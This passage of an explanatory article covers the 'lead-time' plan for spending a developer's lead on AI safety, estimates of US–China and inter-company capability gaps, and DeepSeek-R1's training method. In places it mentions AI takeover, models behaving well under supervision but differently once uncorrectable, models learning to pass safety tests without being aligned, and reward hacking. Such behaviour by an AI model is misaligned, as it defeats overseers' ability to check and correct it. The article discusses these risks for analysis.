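# The lead-time strategy for AI safety and its erosion

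## What was the plan to spend a lead on safety?

The lead-time strategy is a plan for building very powerful artificial intelligence without losing control of it. A careful developer gets ahead of its rivals, slows down or stops when its systems start to become dangerous, and uses the time before the others catch up to make those systems safe. OpenAI wrote a version of the idea into its Charter in 2018. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, developed it in more detail in 2022 and 2023, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to competition between countries in 2024.

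The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer's lead, or lead time, is the months or years its nearest rival would need to match what it can do now. For the follower, the same gap is a lag, so a developer with an eight-month lag reaches a given level eight months after the leader. A fast follower is a developer that reproduces frontier abilities soon after others show they are possible. Spending, or burning, a lead means slowing or stopping capability work while still ahead and using the time for safety.

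The safety work is mostly alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems by trial and error, rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, rather than writing in their aims directly. This can produce a system that behaves well under supervision and differently once nobody can correct it. It is hard to predict how someone will act once they have power over you from how they acted without it, which Karnofsky called the King Lear problem. He and the others worry most about AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes.

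Many of these writers expected the hardest alignment work to fall in a short period, just before or just after AI systems can do AI research themselves. One reason is that nobody can study a system that does not exist yet, and methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) reported that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The other reason is that progress could become much faster once AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an early-2025 plan for an imaginary company near the frontier, the company thinks vastly superhuman AI might arrive within a year of automated AI software research. Aschenbrenner similarly expected as many as 100 million "human-equivalent" automated researchers,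 who could make a decade's progress in one year, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized*. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028.

The same systems could also do safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued for trying extremely hard to use AI labor on the alignment problem, and he regards automating alignment research as especially important. If that works, a month of delay when AI systems can do this research well could improve safety far more than a month years earlier. The later delay would also still come before the handoff, when people let AI systems take over safety research and the building of later systems. These are the reasons for the advice to save the lead and use it late.

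### The plan in its own texts

Researchers at Oxford had built formal models of a race between careless AI developers by 2013, but the best-known early commitment is in OpenAI's Charter. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions," so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

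The clause is a promise by a developer that is behind to stop competing. If every follower made and kept this promise, the leader could take as long as it liked without being overtaken. But the Charter bound only OpenAI, and OpenAI would have had a large say in which rivals counted as safety-conscious. The Charter also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI therefore meant to compete hard for years and then stop at a point it would help to identify.

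People already disagreed in 2023 about whether to believe such a promise. *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the clause in a milder form, about helping other organizations advance safety instead of racing them at a late stage. Scott Alexander, reviewing the document in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared it to a fine climate statement from ExxonMobil that offered no apology for the past and no change in the present, only good conduct at some indefinite later point. He added that the promise was more believable from OpenAI, since an AI company can have real reasons to move fast now and carefully later. Three years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles. In *Our principles* (2026), he wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems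 before going further. The document does not promise to stop competing, an omission that Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) pointed out the next day.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky analyzed what an AI company on the verge of a breakthrough could do about alignment. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, he asked how such a company, which he called Magma, should deal with everyone else. In his scenario, Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years before anyone else has much chance of deploying something comparable.

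Karnofsky would have Magma use this time to align its own systems, guard them against theft, share safety findings, and make deals with other companies, including mergers, so that each has less reason to hurry. Once Magma has systems that are both powerful and safe, it should use them to reduce the danger from other developers' AI, for instance by finding and patching security holes or by speeding up alignment research. Magma needs the lead for both jobs, because a developer that makes only its own AI safe is still exposed to the next developer's. Magma also keeps trying to stay ahead throughout, and Karnofsky noted that this could make the whole episode last longer than the original window.

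Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) described the problem for a wider audience. Cautious developers have to move fast enough that other people's AI systems cannot overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves. Even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one, Karnofsky found the situation "nerve-wracking," because so many players might skip the extra effort.

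By the following summer, when Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky had a four-part "playbook": alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful but careful AI companies. A careful company that was merely competitive could earn money for alignment work, set an example in security and governance, and give worried researchers experience and standing. One with a lead of several months could do much more, running huge amounts of automated alignment research on the first roughly human-level systems and producing convincing demonstrations of risk if that research failed. Karnofsky called the careful-company part the trickiest of the four, with the largest possible downside. He also disclosed that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and said they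 would put safety first. He later went to work there.

In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published online in June 2024, the leader became a coalition of countries. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the United States and its allies needed a "healthy lead" over China, say two years. His main reasons were military, but he also wanted the lead as a margin for error. The democracies could "cash in" parts of it, for example by delaying six months during the rapid progress after AI research is automated, or by giving a large fraction of their compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) to alignment. With a lead of two months, he thought, they would almost certainly race on without any such delay.

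Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty between equals as "fanciful." If being months behind could mean being behind for good, either side could gain too much by secretly breaking the treaty. He thought a deal would become possible only once the United States was clearly going to win and could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference. His figures of two years, two months and six months are judgments, with no calculation behind them. The argument also has a tension, because the more decisive a short lead is, the more it will frighten the rival and the harder the rival will try to close the gap or sabotage the leader. Aschenbrenner himself warned of strong incentives for a first strike.

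Inside the AI safety field, the plan in mid-2024 was less militaristic. According to one supporter's reconstruction from April 2026, the first step was to gain "time to burn," preferably through conditional commitments, in which companies promise to pause or add safeguards if their models reach specified danger levels. Winning the race with many months to spare was a distant second choice. Researchers would then get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful. Their alignment methods would have to hold only for models able to double or triple research output. Finally, researchers would turn that work into technical and policy solutions for the much stronger systems to come. This last step got the least attention, and many hoped to improvise it. Supporters put much of their effort into Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical alignment methods for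 existing models. Not everyone in the field shared the plan; one reader of the reconstruction thought it was really the plan of people around Constellation, a research center in Berkeley.

### Four conditions

These versions differ over who should lead and what would justify a slowdown, but any plan to spend a lead on safety needs four things to be true:

1. A lead exists over every rival that would not also slow down.
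2. The lead survives while the leader is spending it.
3. The leader is willing to spend it.
4. The leader can turn the time gained into enough safety.

A lead matters only against rivals that would not also slow down. A competitor one month behind is no threat to the plan if it would stop at the same point, as OpenAI promised in its Charter and as Karnofsky's deals between companies would arrange. A reckless competitor further back may determine how much time the leader can spend on safety. Theft can also shrink a lead quickly. Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their key methods or the finished models, and he wanted the companies locked down to prevent this.

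On willingness, Karnofsky observed that until AI systems are actually dangerous, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to be relevant later. This counts against his own proposal, since outsiders cannot be sure whether a company will eventually stop or go on making this argument. As for turning time into safety, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI after four years of safety work there, wrote in January 2025 that no lab had a solution to alignment. A pause gives researchers time to look for a solution, but they may not find one.

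The plan works only if all four conditions hold at once. If each independently had a 70% chance of holding, the plan would succeed about 24% of the time. But the conditions are linked. A short lead makes a leader less willing to spend any of it, as in Aschenbrenner's two-month case, and a leader that doubts its researchers can use the time has little reason to give up its position. A long lead helps with both problems but doesn't solve either.

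### A developer nine months ahead

If a developer is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses its capability work for *P* months, its remaining lead is *L* − *rP* months, where *r* is the rival's actual pace divided by its expected pace. For example, a developer that is nine months ahead in January and pauses for six months will still be three months ahead if the rival moves at the expected pace (*r* = 1).

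When everything goes to plan, *r* is 1, and the developer ends the pause in July and starts work on its next model still three months ahead. Its researchers have spent the half-year, and most of its compute, on a model that can do much of their work. They have found a serious fault in how that model pursues its goals, fixed the training process that caused it, and have good evidence that the fix will work in the next model.

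Now suppose the nine-month estimate was wrong because it was based on the rival's public products, and the rival had a better model in-house that put it only two months behind. The rival catches up in March, and by July it is four months past the point where the developer stopped. Unless the rival also pauses, the most dangerous work is now being done by people who have not done the safety research and may not want it.

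Even a correctly estimated lead may not last. The rival might learn enough from the developer's publications and products to work at one and a half times the expected pace. It would then close the nine-month lead in six months and catch up on the day the pause ends. If someone steals the model in February, most of the lead can disappear within weeks, and the developer has to choose between stopping its safety work early and falling behind.

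The developer may also have a secure nine-month lead and never pause. Its managers might look at a funding round, a large customer and a competitor's product launch, and conclude that the real danger is one model generation away. They may say the same about the next generation. The lead could grow in the meantime, so a large lead is no evidence that the plan is working.

In the last case, which is the least visible from outside, the plan fails even though the developer follows it completely. The developer stops for the full six months and nobody catches up. By July its model passes every safety test, but the researchers cannot tell whether it is aligned or has learned to pass the tests. They can use up the remaining three months or start again with roughly the risk they faced in January.

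### Does seeking a lead feed the race?

The plan has always faced the objection that a careful developer must push the frontier forward to gain a lead. Doing so shows its rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry, which speeds up the race the developer wanted to make safe.

The critics' favorite example is OpenAI's own history, in which a step meant to give the company more time helped show others which technology to pursue. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei, then a leader of OpenAI's safety research and now Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2019 that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because a very large model would lengthen its lead. The result was GPT-3. After OpenAI opened access to it in June 2020, Google's AI lab DeepMind put more resources into language models, researchers at Google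 and Meta pressed their managers to do the same, and interest rose at Chinese companies. However, Google did not fully commit until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged the underlying assumption that AI developers are in an arms race. Grace used a small game to show how much depends on the danger. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that a disaster happens instead and both players lose ten. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, against 0 if both hold back. If the other player builds, joining in is worth −6 and holding back −10, so each player should do whatever the other does.

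With these payoffs, which Grace stressed were invented, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45% and always the worse one if it is above 90%. Between those values, a developer that openly pursues a lead gives the other side its reason to build. Grace added that a win for the more careful side is futile if that side cannot make AI safe enough to survive, which is the fourth condition again. Grace (2026) kept to this position in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

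The usual reply is that someone will build the technology anyway. Grace put it fairly in TIME, writing that if a safer lab pauses, the future may be in the hands of a more reckless one. Karnofsky gave a more careful version in 2023, answering a critic who guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. He wrote that releasing a product some months early is very different from making transformative AI arrive that much earlier, because research continues whether or not the product is out. A careful company could also limit the harm by not releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had. Karnofsky said he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but that one more careful company made much less difference after ChatGPT set off the boom. He remained ambivalent. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he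 also rejected the idea that everyone in the industry wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If most developers do not want to slow down, a careful one that stays out will do little to slow the race.

This reply is much stronger for the years after ChatGPT than for the years before. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not fully commit to ever-larger models until after ChatGPT. By 2023 money and talent were coming into the field from all sides. The two sides also disagree about the value of the months lost and gained. If the critic's guess was right and the careful developer later manages a six-month pause, the world gains a net of only one to three months. Defenders of the plan can answer that the months lost came early, when researchers had only weak models to study, and that the months gained would come when AI systems could do much of the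 safety work. That trade helps only if the developer actually pauses when the time comes.

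## How far ahead is the leader, and how is that measured?

Researchers cannot observe a lead directly, so they estimate it from released models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They can subtract the follower's score from the leader's on a given date, which gives a gap in points, or count the time between the dates on which the two developers reached the same score, which gives a gap in months. If the leader's best model scores 160 today, the follower's has just reached 152, and the leader reached 152 six months ago, the follower is 8 points or six months behind.

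Months are the natural unit for planning a pause, but published figures in months nearly always look backward, giving the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. A leader considering a pause needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two numbers agree only if both developers improve at the same steady pace. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Chinese models in July 2026. The backward-looking gap was about five months, and the forward-looking gap was between eight and a half and eleven months, depending on whose trend one extends.

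Lags also depend on when they are measured. A follower's lag drops when it releases a strong model, then grows by a month every month until its next release. Launch-day comparisons, which get most of the press coverage, therefore understate the follower's usual lag.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most useful long record is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is unsuitable for comparing models released years apart, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy one.

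The method comes from the statistics of school exams. It assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how fast scores rise as capability increases from there. Fitting all the results at once allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150.

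The frontier has climbed this scale faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since then, against 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way. A follower that stayed 7 points behind the leader would therefore have gone from about 14 months behind at the old pace to six months behind at the new one.

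Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score and counted the time since the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

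Epoch AI has compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Its October 2025 analysis found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

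The two comparisons have different results even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American models are closed. One reason is that the best open-weight models were not always Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, was ahead of every Chinese model on the index when it came out in July 2024. The other reason is that Epoch AI used a more lenient test for open-weight models.

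### Why 8 points is not four months

At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Epoch AI's figure for the same gap is four months. The difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a follower has caught up.

Every ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. By this test, an open model can count as level even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

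Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, shows how much the rule matters. It scored 151.6 in that analysis. The first model to score at least that high was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, with 153.5, so by the strict rule Kimi was five months behind at release. But the difference between them is under 2 points, well within the margin of error. If that is too small to count, no model clearly beat Kimi's score until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025 at the earliest, and the lag falls to just over four months.

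A third estimate assumes that the frontier rises steadily between releases. In practice it moves in steps, and it stayed near 150 from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro's in November. A straight line between those two models reaches Kimi's score of 151.6 in late September, nearly seven months before Kimi's release. Dividing the gap in points by the yearly trend assumes the same kind of steady rise.

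Four months is roughly the age of the newest closed model that the open one might plausibly match, and seven months is the gap between two trends. A developer planning a pause would be safer using the lower number, since overestimating a lead is more dangerous than underestimating it. But Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimate is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

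### Measures that disagree

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a much smaller gap. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026. The figure comes from a leaderboard on which people vote for whichever of two answers they prefer, and the votes are converted into chess-style ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, about 40 points above ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

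A percentage of such a rating means little, because the zero point is arbitrary. On the usual chess scale, a 40-point advantage means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This small advantage may understate the gap in ability, because voters often ask things that a much weaker model can answer just as pleasantly, and they may not notice which of two answers to a difficult question is wrong. On the same leaderboard, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1 in February 2025. By this measure, the gap had grown in the year before the headlines about near-parity.

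The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a far larger gap. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which the standards agency NIST published in May 2026, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own test results implied about two months. CAISI's statistical method resembles Epoch AI's, but CAISI fitted it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ). On the scale CAISI reported, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 12 times as high.

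The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On a public set of mathematics contest problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% right and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, they were 46% and 79%. A developer chooses which results to publish and can train toward public tests, and public questions can leak into the training data. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results. It is a US government body comparing American and Chinese models, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

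Epoch AI's later score for DeepSeek V4 Pro supports CAISI's estimate. The model scored 149.2, just below GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. However, Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost 2 points higher in the same data. The difference between "four months" and "eight months" in the spring of 2026 therefore depends partly on which Chinese model one tests.

None of these measures covers models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company gave it to selected organizations on April 7. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. In late March, OpenAI's best public model was more than 3 points ahead of Anthropic's, but Anthropic probably had the stronger model in-house, unless OpenAI was also holding one back. Leaving out unreleased models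 can understate or overstate a lead, since the follower may have one too, as in the example of the nine-month lead that was really two months.

### The American lead over China since 2023

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 show the gap in points over almost three years. The margin of error is about 2 or 3 points for recent models but as much as 7 for the earliest ones in the table, so the first gaps are rough. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new results arrive, so scores are best compared within a single version of the index.

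| End of | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Yi-34B (117.0) | 9.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Qwen2-72B (125.3) | 4.7 |
| January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 5.2 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 8.6 |
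| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 10.7 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 |

In points, the gap between the frontier and the best Chinese model shrank until January 2025, more than tripled by April 2026, and then halved in four months. The lag in months, meaning the time since the frontier passed the best Chinese model's level, fell from eight and a half at the end of 2025 to about five and a half at the end of April 2026, even though the gap in points grew. This happened because the frontier gained only about 3 points between April and October 2025 and then sped up. By crossing that 3-point range, Kimi K2.6 made up several months, while the newest American models extended their lead in points.

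On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" for the first time. In late 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more.

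A popular index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines benchmarks into a score out of 100, supported this. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. scaling01 converted the result into a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, so it was closer to a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

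From a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3. The model scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. Epoch AI later scored Kimi almost 2 points higher, but still between the same two models, so the estimate held. On Epoch AI's advanced mathematics tests, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot AI had published results on 35 benchmarks, none of them a serious test of mathematics or cyberattack skills, and Kimi beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them.

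The British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their benchmarks measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Within about a week, Kimi K3 had been described as weeks behind, five months behind, and less than half as capable, each time based on a test. For a plan about dangerous capabilities, the cyber result is arguably more relevant than an index of everyday usefulness.

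Reports of a shrinking gap continued into the autumn. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who estimated that China trailed the US by 6% in June, 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, again a record low. As with Stanford's figures, nobody can convert these percentages into time without knowing how quickly the leaders are still improving, because the last few percent on a test can take as long as all the progress before them.

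By then the best American models were improving again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is 8 or 9 points above Kimi K3's 157, about the same gap as at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI re-estimates its scores and has changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It also leaves out Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on October 23 and probably narrowed the gap.

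In early December the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) pointed out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Chinese models had dropped out of Artificial Analysis's top ten. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with a score of 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47.

Much of the increase in the gap, from 3 points in the summer to 18 in November, comes from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private questions. Qi noted that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, but considered the new version better because it measures long, difficult work that older benchmarks missed. If Qi is right, some of the gap that appeared in November already existed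 in July.

But some of the widening is probably new. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly the same score, 46 to 47, but put it only 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models, which implies a top score of about 58. If that figure comes from the revised index before the latest American releases, those releases raised the top score by about 7 points on an unchanged test. EconoTimes, however, presented Kimi as evidence that the gap was narrowing, because Kimi had matched an American closed model on another index within 93 days.

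Estimates of the gap in months also differ. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in the same outlet that the lag could reach nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). A nine-month lag would be above the average since 2023 but well within the range.

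The American lead fell from an estimated three years to well under one by January 2025. Since then it has moved between roughly four and nine months, shrinking after strong Chinese releases and growing after strong American ones, so the evidence does not support a steady erosion. On the ECI, the lead in points was larger in autumn 2026 than in January 2025. Preference votes also showed a wider gap in 2026 than in early 2025, and only Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages fell to new lows in mid-2026. How far the lead has grown since October is uncertain, because the clearest sign of growth coincided with a change of test.

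### The gaps between companies

A company that wants to pause has to worry about every other developer, including those in its own country. At the end of August 2026, Epoch AI's scores put the main developers in this order:

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
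| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was far too small to be sure that Anthropic was really ahead. The six developers below them were within about 2 points of one another, and the Chinese and American companies were thoroughly mixed. Google DeepMind's entry was a small, fast model, so it may understate what the company could do.

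The order also changes quickly. Google DeepMind led the index for 23 days in late 2025, from the release of Gemini 3 Pro to that of GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI then led for six months, until Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, and later regained first place with GPT-6 Astra. xAI, Elon Musk's company, was less than a point from the frontier when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 and more than 6 points away a year later. Google DeepMind fell behind in the first half of 2026 but was level with OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index by December. No company has kept a clear public lead over all the others for long, although several have opened a lead over particular rivals.

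Which model leads depends on the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Claude led in software engineering by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the next generation, based on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. If the dangerous period begins when AI systems can build their successors, a lead in software may matter more than a lead in mathematics.

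It is also unclear how much a few index points matter in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The usable lead

Only rivals that keep working can cut a pause short, so the leader's usable lead is its lead over the closest of those rivals. The average gap between two countries can be much larger.

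Suppose Anthropic had paused at the end of August 2026, and any rival that didn't pause had kept gaining 14 points a year, which is close to Moonshot AI's recent pace. If Anthropic had paused alone, OpenAI would have caught up in about three weeks. If OpenAI had paused too, Moonshot AI would have been the next to catch up, after a little over four months.

If OpenAI and every Chinese developer had agreed to stop but Google DeepMind had not, the usable lead would have been about four and a half months, barely longer than with no Chinese agreement at all. If Google DeepMind had also agreed but xAI had not, the lead would have been a little over five months. A treaty with China would therefore have added almost nothing to Anthropic's lead unless the other American companies also held back. If only the American companies had agreed, Moonshot AI would have caught up at about the same point.

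These calculations are at least as uncertain as the scores they use, and they would be wrong if any rival had a better model in-house. EconoTimes later reported that Amazon's model Ergo reached Claude Fable 5's level on one benchmark index 177 days after Fable 5's release, which gives a rough check. By that measure, Anthropic's lead over Amazon was nearly six months, counted forward from the release as a planner would want. But Anthropic could not have spent those months on safety unless OpenAI and several others had also waited.

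Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" was two years. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured between the United States and China since 2023 is 14 months. In August 2026, the leading company, acting alone, had a lead of less than one month.

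## What did DeepSeek-R1 show in January 2025?

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced the first model of this kind. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper explaining how to train it. The release became the best-known case of a fast follower catching up, and it is good evidence that secrecy does not protect a new method for long. It is much weaker evidence that China had caught up in AI overall, or that the gap would stay small.

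### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model called o1. Before answering, o1 writes out a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps in which it can check results, correct mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. On a single try, the earlier GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%.

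OpenAI did not publish the training data, the scoring method or the amount of compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor the model's reasoning without training it to look acceptable, and "competitive advantage." Rivals could have used the raw text to train their own models.

But OpenAI still said in the announcement that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also said that results kept improving with more of this training and when the model had more time to think. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked, roughly what it involved, and what scores to aim for.

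### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described the whole procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. The company had already trained it to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books.

They first used this base model to make an experimental model called R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The training repeated one loop:

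1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task, and an instruction to reason before answering.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts.
3. A program checks the final answers, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gives a separate reward for following the required format.
4. The training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely in future and the worse ones less likely.

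This loop does not grade the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not use a second AI model as a judge because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

The algorithm in the fourth step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had proposed earlier in 2024. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

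*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

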